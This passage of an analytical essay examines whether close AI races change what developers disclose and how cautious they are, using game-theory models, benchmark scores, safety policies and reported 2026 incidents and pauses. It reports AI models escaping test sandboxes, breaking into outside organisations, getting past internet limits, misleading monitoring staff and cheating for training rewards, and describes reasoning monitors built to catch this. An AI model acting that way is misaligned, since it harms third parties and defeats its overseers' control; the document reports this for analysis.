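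If the leader shares its discoveries instead, the gap stays near three years. The laggard can still threaten to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. The laggard's ability to catch up, a danger in an ordinary race, therefore helps sustain the agreement.

Stafford and Trager compare this with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which countries give up nuclear weapons and receive help with civilian nuclear power. They count about 40 countries able to build nuclear weapons and only 9 that have done so. Alliances also discouraged many countries from building them, so the treaty is not the only reason so few have. Some critics think the civilian help spread weapons technology.

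A pact can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. Stafford and Trager add that a leader would often find it hard to profit from discoveries without revealing them in its products. This is less reassuring for AI, because a developer can profit from a hidden system by using it to do research. The laggard might believe it was receiving everything important while the leader's hidden work widened the gap.

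### When would both sides pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked when two states would choose to stop racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost all economically useful thinking. Their model has five main quantities:

| Symbol | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | The leader's advantage in capability | 0 or 0.2 |
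| *W* | How much is at stake between winning and losing. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*. | 1 |
| *C* | How bad a catastrophe would be, compared with how good a safe win would be | Varies |
| *σ* | Uncertainty about the technology, which leaves more to luck | 0.1 |
| *s* | The chance that a state that races and wins avoids catastrophe | 0.85 |

Each state decides once whether to race or pause. A state that pauses can still win, because pausing in this model means developing AI more slowly and with no risk of catastrophe.

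If two level states both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82%, but if it wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), where *C* is how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good a safe win is. This comes to 0.57 when *C* = 1, so the state races, and 0.45 when *C* = 2, so it prefers to pause. Its preference switches when *C* is about 1.59.

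That calculation assumes the rival also pauses. If the rival races, pausing leaves a state with only an 18% chance of winning, while the rival may still cause a catastrophe. Pausing is then better only if *C* is above about 8.86. When *C* is between 1.59 and 8.86, both states will pause if they trust each other to do so, and both will race if they don't.

A lead changes the problem. With an advantage of 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both states pause or both race. The laggard can raise its own chance from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses, and it gives this up only if *C* is above about 3.56. The formulas give these stable outcomes:

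| How bad a catastrophe is (*C*) | Level states | One state leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 4 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

A close race makes a mutual pause possible even when the states are less afraid of catastrophe, but they have to trust each other. When one state has a clear lead, the laggard must be more afraid before it will stop. Once it is that afraid, trust matters less, because the leader would pause anyway.

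Roussel and colleagues conjecture that a pause would be easier to sustain if states were less certain who was ahead. This example supports the conjecture. If both states know that one of them leads by 0.2 but not which one, each would join a mutual pause once *C* is above about 0.72. Racing would raise a state's chance of winning only from 50% to 67%, because in many cases it would have won or lost regardless. Disclosing who leads could remove this reason to cooperate.

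A believable promise to share the benefits could also make a pause more attractive, even if nobody became more worried about catastrophe. If such a promise made losing to a safe rival worth 0.3 instead of 0, level states would consider a mutual pause once *C* was above about 0.81, down from 1.59.

The model comes from a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The 15% risk estimate is based on surveys of researchers. A government's decision depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be, and Roussel and colleagues rely on polls, open letters and summits to argue that this concern is growing. Such sources are weak evidence that any government would accept a serious disadvantage to avoid the risk.

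The model also leaves out the difficulty of checking that a rival has paused. To trust a pause, states need to know whether their rivals are still developing new systems, but they do not need to know who is ahead. An inspector could confirm that a training run had stopped without reporting how capable the system was.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players of the game Intelligence Rising struggled to establish trust even after agreeing to slow down and concentrate on safety, and that deception was common. Companies in the game often told governments that safety was important to them while giving it low priority in their own work.

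## What have AI companies disclosed and withheld in a close race?

The AI companies' conduct is more direct evidence than formal models or studies of other industries. The two leading companies have been in a close race, judging by the products they sell to the public.

### How close the race is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top-scoring model has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

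In some of those changes, a company overtook its own earlier model. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes from one company to another since March 2023.

Epoch AI's figures for mid-June 2026 show which companies were close. The last column of this table converts points into time, using Epoch's finding that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

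| Company | Model | Score | Distance behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | About a week |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | About 5 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | About 6 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | About 7 months |

OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level, and the other companies were further behind. In September, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, a difference of about seven weeks of progress. Their order is uncertain, because Epoch's margins of error for the top models in June were more than ten points wide, and it also varies by type of work. Astra set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 beat it by 167 to 164 in software engineering.

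Companies that publish their models' weights limit how far the public can fall behind, since nobody can take back a model that people have downloaded. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best of these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. Epoch's figure is lower because it counted an open model as having caught up once there was a reasonable chance it was as good. When it required a strictly higher score, the lag was six months. In October, Epoch put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. It also found that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14.

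None of these measurements includes the best unreleased models. Epoch acknowledges that leading companies sometimes withhold them for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Brinton estimates that Anthropic's internal models were about 5 points ahead of its public ones on average, more than twice the gap between Astra and Fable 5.1. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure which company is ahead, or whether the race is as close as it looks.

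### A new model every few weeks

If the argument for a close race is right, nearly level companies will keep releasing their best work, and they have released a great deal. According to Epoch's data, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and then a new version about every seven weeks, reaching GPT-5.5 by April 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on 5 February 2026. By contrast, during the year when GPT-4 had the highest score, no company, including OpenAI, released a model that scored higher. OpenAI may have been holding back a better model that year, or it may not have had one.

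The companies also publicise what their unreleased models can do. Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician produced with an unreleased Claude, Mills describes an unreleased OpenAI model that helped generate proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had briefed journalists on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. Such announcements can impress investors and recruits without giving customers or rivals anything to use. The public learns roughly how far the technology has come, but outside scientists cannot test the model for faults.

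### Models the public cannot use

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 without releasing it to the public. On 7 April, it published a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reported that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for public release because of its hacking ability, and gave access to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic had already privately warned senior American officials that Mythos would make massive cyberattacks more likely, according to a March Axios report relayed by Daily Caller News Foundation's *Big Tech Knows New AI Models Ripe For Cyberattacks*.

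The public therefore learned a lot about a model it could not use. The system card even described how Mythos escaped from the closed environment where Anthropic was testing it, which a researcher discovered when the model emailed him. Economists would usually expect a company to hide such a failure from its customers, but Big Technology asked whether "most dangerous" had become a way of saying "most powerful". If it has, companies have a commercial reason to publicise alarming failures that also make their models look impressive.

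In September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to paying customers. But it reserved the model's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Mills reported on 24 November that OpenAI and Anthropic were keeping back far more powerful models, but she gave no scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models were six months or two years ahead of the public ones. OpenAI was still selling new models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which Exame reported were released on 17 November and were separate from the systems in Mills' report. *AI 2027* describes a similar pattern, in which OpenBrain sells a good model while keeping back a better one, but unlike OpenBrain, OpenAI had a close rival.

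### Why did the companies hold these models back?

Anthropic withheld Mythos, its best model, even though its main rival's public product was ahead on Epoch's index. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic's best public model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 155.6, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9. If withholding a model depended on having a large lead, Anthropic should have found this hard. The company in the earlier numerical example, which can only hide what its rivals have not yet matched, would have released something better at once. Anthropic waited until June to put Claude Fable 5 on sale.

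This evidence is limited because the two scores were within each other's margins of error, and customers who mainly wanted a programming assistant may have preferred Anthropic's product anyway. Mythos may also have been far ahead of any model OpenAI had internally, in which case Anthropic had a large lead that the public scores did not show.

Anthropic said it limited access to the model because of the danger of cyberattacks. Big Technology asked whether this was a cover for a shortage of computing power. A shortage would explain why only about 50 organisations got access, although Anthropic could also have rationed the model by charging more for it. Several of those organisations make or defend software that much of the world relies on, which fits the safety explanation, but they are also rich companies that any seller would like as customers. Both reasons could be true, and the published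 accounts don't show whether Anthropic acted on one or both.

Mills' sources gave safety as the reason for withholding the models in the November report. They said researchers had found no reliable way to control the most advanced models, which get better at cheating for rewards in training as they become more capable. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources had little reason to flatter their employers, and several feared that executives would put profit first. But they were anonymous, and the companies confirmed much less. OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Neither has announced a general halt to releases.

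None of these accounts gives a lead as the reason for withholding the models. If safety was the reason, competition was too weak to override it for these models, which should reassure people who worry that close rivals will not wait. But these cases also weaken the expectation that a close race will keep the public informed, because the public learned about the November models mainly from employees, and a company can keep using a model for research while customers wait for it.

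The companies may also find a way to earn money from models they never release. According to Business Today, one option is to offer access only through applications for business, science and mathematics instead of giving the public the full capabilities. In July, the newsletter Big Technology similarly suggested that a company with a narrow lead might keep its best model private and sell products built on it. Such products would reduce the commercial cost of withholding a model, even in a close race.

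### Methods

AI companies used to publish much more of their research. Google had published several hundred AI studies since 2019, but in early 2023 it began holding back papers until it had used the findings in its own products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Google was partly reacting to ChatGPT, which it thought had benefited from its published papers. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so widely, because AGI would be too powerful to give away. Companies might also fear lawsuits over copyrighted training data, according to Fox Business.

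Google's restriction is consistent with the evidence from patents and scientific papers, where firms disclosed less when competitors could use their ideas. But the timing does not fit the simple claim that a close race caused it. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and led for a year, so companies were becoming more secretive about methods when the measured lead was largest. Both the leading company and the one trying to catch up had reasons to publish less.

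The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, risks and the use of their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. GPT-4 lost its long lead between the first two editions, and no company had regained a lead that long by the third. The closeness of the race alone therefore cannot explain both the rise and the fall.

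Much of the rise in 2024 came from companies giving the researchers previously unpublished information, which suggests that asking helps. The 2025 edition covered different companies and added new questions, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. IBM scored 95 that year, while the leading AI companies ranked in the middle. IBM was not competing to build the most capable model, and may have had less to lose by explaining how it built its own.

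On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published figures on pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text before any training for particular tasks. Companies usually guard such figures as trade secrets, as Hindustan Times noted in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

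Pachocki measures progress by log-perplexity, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A lower number means better prediction. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code that they have not seen in training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct piece a probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 (40%), and the model that began solving open mathematical problems scored about 0.76 (47%). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

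He wants developers to agree not to cross a limit until they can better understand and monitor their models. He suggested neither a first limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He acknowledged that companies' numbers are hard to compare because they use different training data and tests, and that log-perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining. The blogger thezvi observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress must have come from something the scores don't measure.

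The essay reveals how fast OpenAI's pretraining is improving without explaining how to copy it. This is close to what Cotra most wanted companies to publish. Cotra, who now works at METR, welcomed the essay and hoped other companies would publish their own figures.

Competition does not obviously explain this disclosure. Pachocki wrote that the figures give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive he did not mention. The figures make its progress look impressive, and a company gains influence when its industry adopts its metrics.

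Other companies' responses look a little like unravelling, in which each firm publishes so that nobody mistakes it for a worse one. Microsoft quickly announced that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. It could make the comparison because it had OpenAI's permission to use the test and breaks text into pieces the same way OpenAI does. Anthropic published nothing. As thezvi explained, it had just sold shares to the public and was in a "quiet period", during which securities law makes new statements risky, until 14 December. Readers cannot tell whether a silent company has poor results, wants to protect its results or has been advised by lawyers to wait.

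### Failures

News of the 2026 incidents reached the public in different ways. The dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), and unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

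| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public heard | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own models. OpenAI published its technical report in August. |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic announced it, two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement |
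| An OpenAI research model got past limits on its internet access | 20 September | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI reported it, and published more about its response on 18 November |

OpenAI could not have kept the attack on Hugging Face secret, because Hugging Face disclosed it first. Anthropic announced its incidents more than three months after the earliest one. The delay may reflect poor monitoring more than secrecy, since a company can only disclose what it has noticed. In September, OpenAI disclosed a failure within five days of discovering it, although the news could have driven customers to Anthropic.

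Competition for customers would normally discourage such admissions, but other pressures could explain them. After the Hugging Face attack, journalists and officials were watching for similar cases, and a company that stayed silent risked a worse scandal if somebody else revealed the incident. An admission also harms a company less when its main rival has just made a similar one. Legal reporting duties may have contributed too.

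The public usually hears about an incident if it harms someone outside the company, because the victim can report it. When a model misleads the staff monitoring it, there is no outside victim to do so. The claims that internal models had done this reached the public through Mills' anonymous sources. Known incidents don't show how many others the companies have kept secret, so they are a poor guide to whether competition makes companies more open about failures.

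### How much of this comes from the close race?

The frequent releases and published scores are what one would expect if close rivals had to show customers what they can do. But Mythos and the models in Mills' report show that a close race doesn't always prevent companies from hiding their best systems. Two companies that are level with each other can still hold back their best models, particularly when the next competitor is months behind, as Google was in June.

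Competition also seems to have led companies to disclose mainly information that sells products, including many benchmark scores and mathematical proofs. The information most useful for judging danger usually came out for other reasons. Pachocki published the pretraining figures to argue for common limits, Hugging Face reported an attack on itself, and employees talked to a journalist.

It is harder to say what would have happened if one company had been far ahead. The only long measured lead was GPT-4's, in 2023 and early 2024, and much else changed after it ended. Models became good enough at hacking to give their makers a new reason to withhold them. The companies also gained far more revenue, new legal duties and, in Anthropic's case, public shareholders. If companies now restrict their best models more than they did in 2023, the models' greater danger could explain it even if the size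 of the lead had no effect.

A close race may affect what companies disclose, but disclosure may also have made the race closer. Google believed that its own papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic are also not independent cases, because they hire from the same pool of researchers, answer to the same government and react to each other's announcements within days. A fair test would compare companies with similar models and rules but leads of different sizes, and the AI industry has not yet provided one.

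## Have AI companies become more or less cautious under competition?

Besides holding back a finished model, a cautious company can test for longer, interrupt training, or promise to stop if its models become too dangerous. If a close race makes developers careless, these precautions should become less common too.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. As Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain, this included a commitment to pause development. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its promises to delay now depend on what its competitors are doing. Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and contains these commitments:

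| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and to delay until it can |
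| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's policy does not promise a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, although that is when a race to the bottom is most likely. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, and an April revision made clear that it remains free to do so, but neither statement commits it to pausing.

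The first two promises apply only to future systems. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research appears to have doubled the pace of progress. Even then, Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor was about to catch up, and it admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Such evidence is harder to get when competitors hide their best models, so a company could have a large lead without knowing that its promise applied.

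Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company wrote that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic weakened its promise because of competition it expected, which is fairly direct evidence that rivalry reduces what a company will commit to.

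In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, making it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. He credits the company for announcing the change in advance. The loss of trust matters if companies can pause together only when each believes the others will, even though Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

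OpenAI's equivalent policy is its *Preparedness Framework*. Since April 2025, it has included a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, but the duty to announce any adjustment makes it easier for outsiders to notice one.

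Because this clause depends on how rivals behave, a large lead would not remove the pressure on OpenAI to relax its rules. A competitor a year behind could still give it a reason to do so by releasing a dangerous system.

In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. In August it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes OpenAI described at the time added requirements, especially for models still in training.

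### Less time for tests

The clearest sign that companies are reducing safety effort is a reported cut in testing time. In April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

OpenAI could hardly avoid shortening its testing somewhat, because it was releasing a new version about every seven weeks. It could not test each one for six months, as it had GPT-4, unless it tested several at once or held back finished models.

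A shorter test can be as strong as a longer one. OpenAI's framework relies on automated tests, supplemented by more detailed reviews, and computers can run many automated tests at once. Small updates to a familiar model may also need less testing than a new model. But automated tests check for problems that somebody has already thought of, and people need time to find the others. The reports suggest that competition reduced testing time at one company, but they don't show how many dangerous faults the company missed as a result.

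### What the companies stopped in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the two leading companies both interrupted their own work while they were nearly level. Such interruptions would be unexpected in a simple race to the bottom. Several affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

The main accounts are OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The length of the September stoppage comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November post.

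| Company | What it stopped | When | How long, and what followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | July | It let work resume case by case, under new controls |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Summer | Two weeks. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Summer | It restarted the run on 28 August |
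| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September | 11 days |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Autumn | It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November | At least six weeks, until January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | Until it is better at detecting misuse |

OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* gives the restart date for the company's largest run. Anthropic had also paused some riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

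The pauses covered different amounts of work. In August, OpenAI stopped only the parts of its Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Some Astra training continued throughout. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said the affected work would stay stopped until it met the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

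GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a planned product. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI later confirmed that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it, the delay for customers was short, at about two and a half to seven weeks. OpenAI has not published enough to show whether it fixed the fault in the newer model.

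### Did the time improve safety?

A pause improves safety only if the company uses it well. OpenAI used the time to isolate its models from the internet and to build a system that monitors their reasoning and actions. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It also said the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

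Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test in which OpenAI ran the new system on the record of the attack on Hugging Face. In the replay, the system alerted OpenAI's security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

This replay is weak evidence on its own, because a company can tune a monitor to catch an attack it has already studied. The September incident was a better test because it was new. The system took less than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. The September incident was probably much easier to trace, but the improvement is still large.

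During its six-week delay, Anthropic is moving technical staff to security and alignment and setting up computing systems that better protect its model weights from theft. The delay was due to end in January, so its results were not known when the company announced it.

### What made them stop?

OpenAI attributed its summer pauses to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks with little human help. The timing supports this explanation. OpenAI stopped the riskiest runs immediately after discovering its role in the attack, nearly two months before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for the industry to slow down. But the attack had harmed another company and embarrassed OpenAI in public, so a purely selfish firm would also have had reason to act.

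Anthropic said its November delay was not a response to any particular incident, but by then it had disclosed break-ins by its own models, and its staff had been pressing for more caution for months. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He also said he thought the company was trying its best.

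Employees have some power because competitors would gladly hire them, so a close race may strengthen the position of staff who want more caution. But it also frightens managers who worry about falling behind. According to Inc. Russia, some employees in Mills's November report feared that competition would influence release decisions.

Political pressure pushed companies toward both caution and speed. Several leading companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Donald Trump to police their own models, but his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause" because China would not. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, said OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

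By the autumn, the hope of joint action may have made it easier for companies to be cautious, since a company has less to lose by slowing down first if it expects its rivals to slow down too. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both said that the industry should slow down, and OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed common limits. But these calls came too late to explain the pauses in July and August, and Anthropic's delay in November did not depend on any rival matching it.

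Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a new model that advances the frontier help with research on future models, except for safety work. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as his company waits on its own. Competition is the most obvious reason for the difference, so the close race seems to have limited Anthropic's caution without eliminating it.

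### Did rivals gain from the pauses?

The pauses were too short to have a clear effect on public scores. At the rate Epoch AI measured, about 14 points a year, a two-week pause amounts to roughly half a point of progress and a six-week delay to about 1.6 points, both far less than Epoch's margins of error. OpenAI still had the highest score in September, after its summer pauses.

Google may have gained ground in the autumn. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker. But it would probably have released them anyway, and nobody has shown that customers switched because OpenAI or Anthropic was late.

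Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its delay, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and its value had fallen from $2 trillion on the first day to about $1.3 trillion, so one day's rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a longer pause. Investors may also have taken the news as a sign that Anthropic was holding back something powerful. Amodei described the delays as costly.

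### How much time can a lead buy?

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, made the best-known case for using a lead this way. Amodei argued that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents could do. He expected that within six to twelve months, more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

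He wanted companies to keep training models, but more slowly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would use the time to run their operations more carefully, work on alignment, test their models, and study what happens inside them. He thought a company that stopped improving its models could still learn almost endlessly from them about how to build AI well.

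A developer acting alone can gain this much time only if its lead is long enough. Amodei also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker.

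Suppose American developers are seven months ahead of a Chinese rival that continues at full speed. If they stop completely, the rival catches up after seven months. If they halve their speed, it catches up after 14 months, and by then they have made seven months' progress. However they spread out the delay, they reach each new level of capability at most seven months later than they would have at full speed, because that is the length of their lead.

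An extra year or two is therefore longer than the lead Amodei describes. The United States would have to extend its lead or persuade China to slow down as well. Amodei proposes to try both, by restricting China's access to advanced chips, protecting models from theft, and seeking international agreements. The two efforts may conflict. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's president, Xi Jinping, dismissed the call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Trump also rejected the call, saying that whoever wins AI wins.

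Alberto suspects that China is far enough behind that the West could slow down modestly and keep its lead. That could be right for a delay of a few months, but it would not justify a two-year delay.

Leads among the American companies are even shorter. In September, the top two were about seven weeks apart on Epoch's index, so a company that delayed by much more than that on its own would lose its place. This is why Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. He acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

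### Is the leader spending its lead or protecting it?

Critics doubt the motives of a leading company that asks everyone to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal, and he does not want the industry to police itself. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects to regulation instead, because he thinks requirements suited to companies that can afford many lawyers would let the existing leaders write the rules and shut out newcomers.

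A slowdown that applied equally to every company would tend to keep them in their current order, whatever its author intended. A delay that only one company accepts is better evidence of sincerity, because it gives rivals time to catch up. Anthropic's six-week delay was of this kind, although it was much shorter than the year or two that Amodei says would help.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported Amodei's call. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. In that case, the hidden gap between internal and public capabilities would grow while the race inside the companies continued. A pause in training makes time for safety work, but a pause in releases does so only if the company also limits how it uses the model internally.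 Anthropic's plan includes both kinds of pause, and its 14-day wait is a limit on internal use.

### The delay of GPT-4

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4 is still the clearest example of a company with a large lead spending time on safety. The company said it had spent part of the six months before the model's release in March 2023 on safety, and GPT-4 then led for about a year. Those six months are roughly four times as long as Anthropic's planned delay in pretraining. OpenAI reportedly cut testing time after its lead had shrunk.

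This fits the idea that a large lead gives a developer time to be careful. But the account of how OpenAI used the time comes from the company itself, and some of the work also made GPT-4 a better product. OpenAI could not have known in 2022 that competitors would take so long to catch up, so it may not have been deliberately using a lead. In the middle of the six months, while holding back GPT-4, it also released ChatGPT, which used an older model and drew Google into a closer race.

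## What do commercial and scientific races show?

OpenAI's long lead with GPT-4 is only one case, and the AI industry is too young to offer many others. Scientists, drug companies and carmakers have raced their rivals for much longer, and official investigators have examined some of the results. The most careful measurements come from structural biology.

### Racing to map a protein

A protein's shape helps determine what it does in the body and which drugs can act on it. To find the shape, biologists grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them, and fit a three-dimensional model to the data. Whoever publishes first gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether this lowers the quality of the work. They studied 20,434 models from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Each was the archive's first model of its protein.

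The archive scores every structure, so Hill and Stein did not have to judge quality themselves. They combined three scores: how fine a detail the X-ray data resolve, how well the model predicts data the scientist set aside, and how often the protein chain bends at unlikely angles. None of these depends on how important the protein is.

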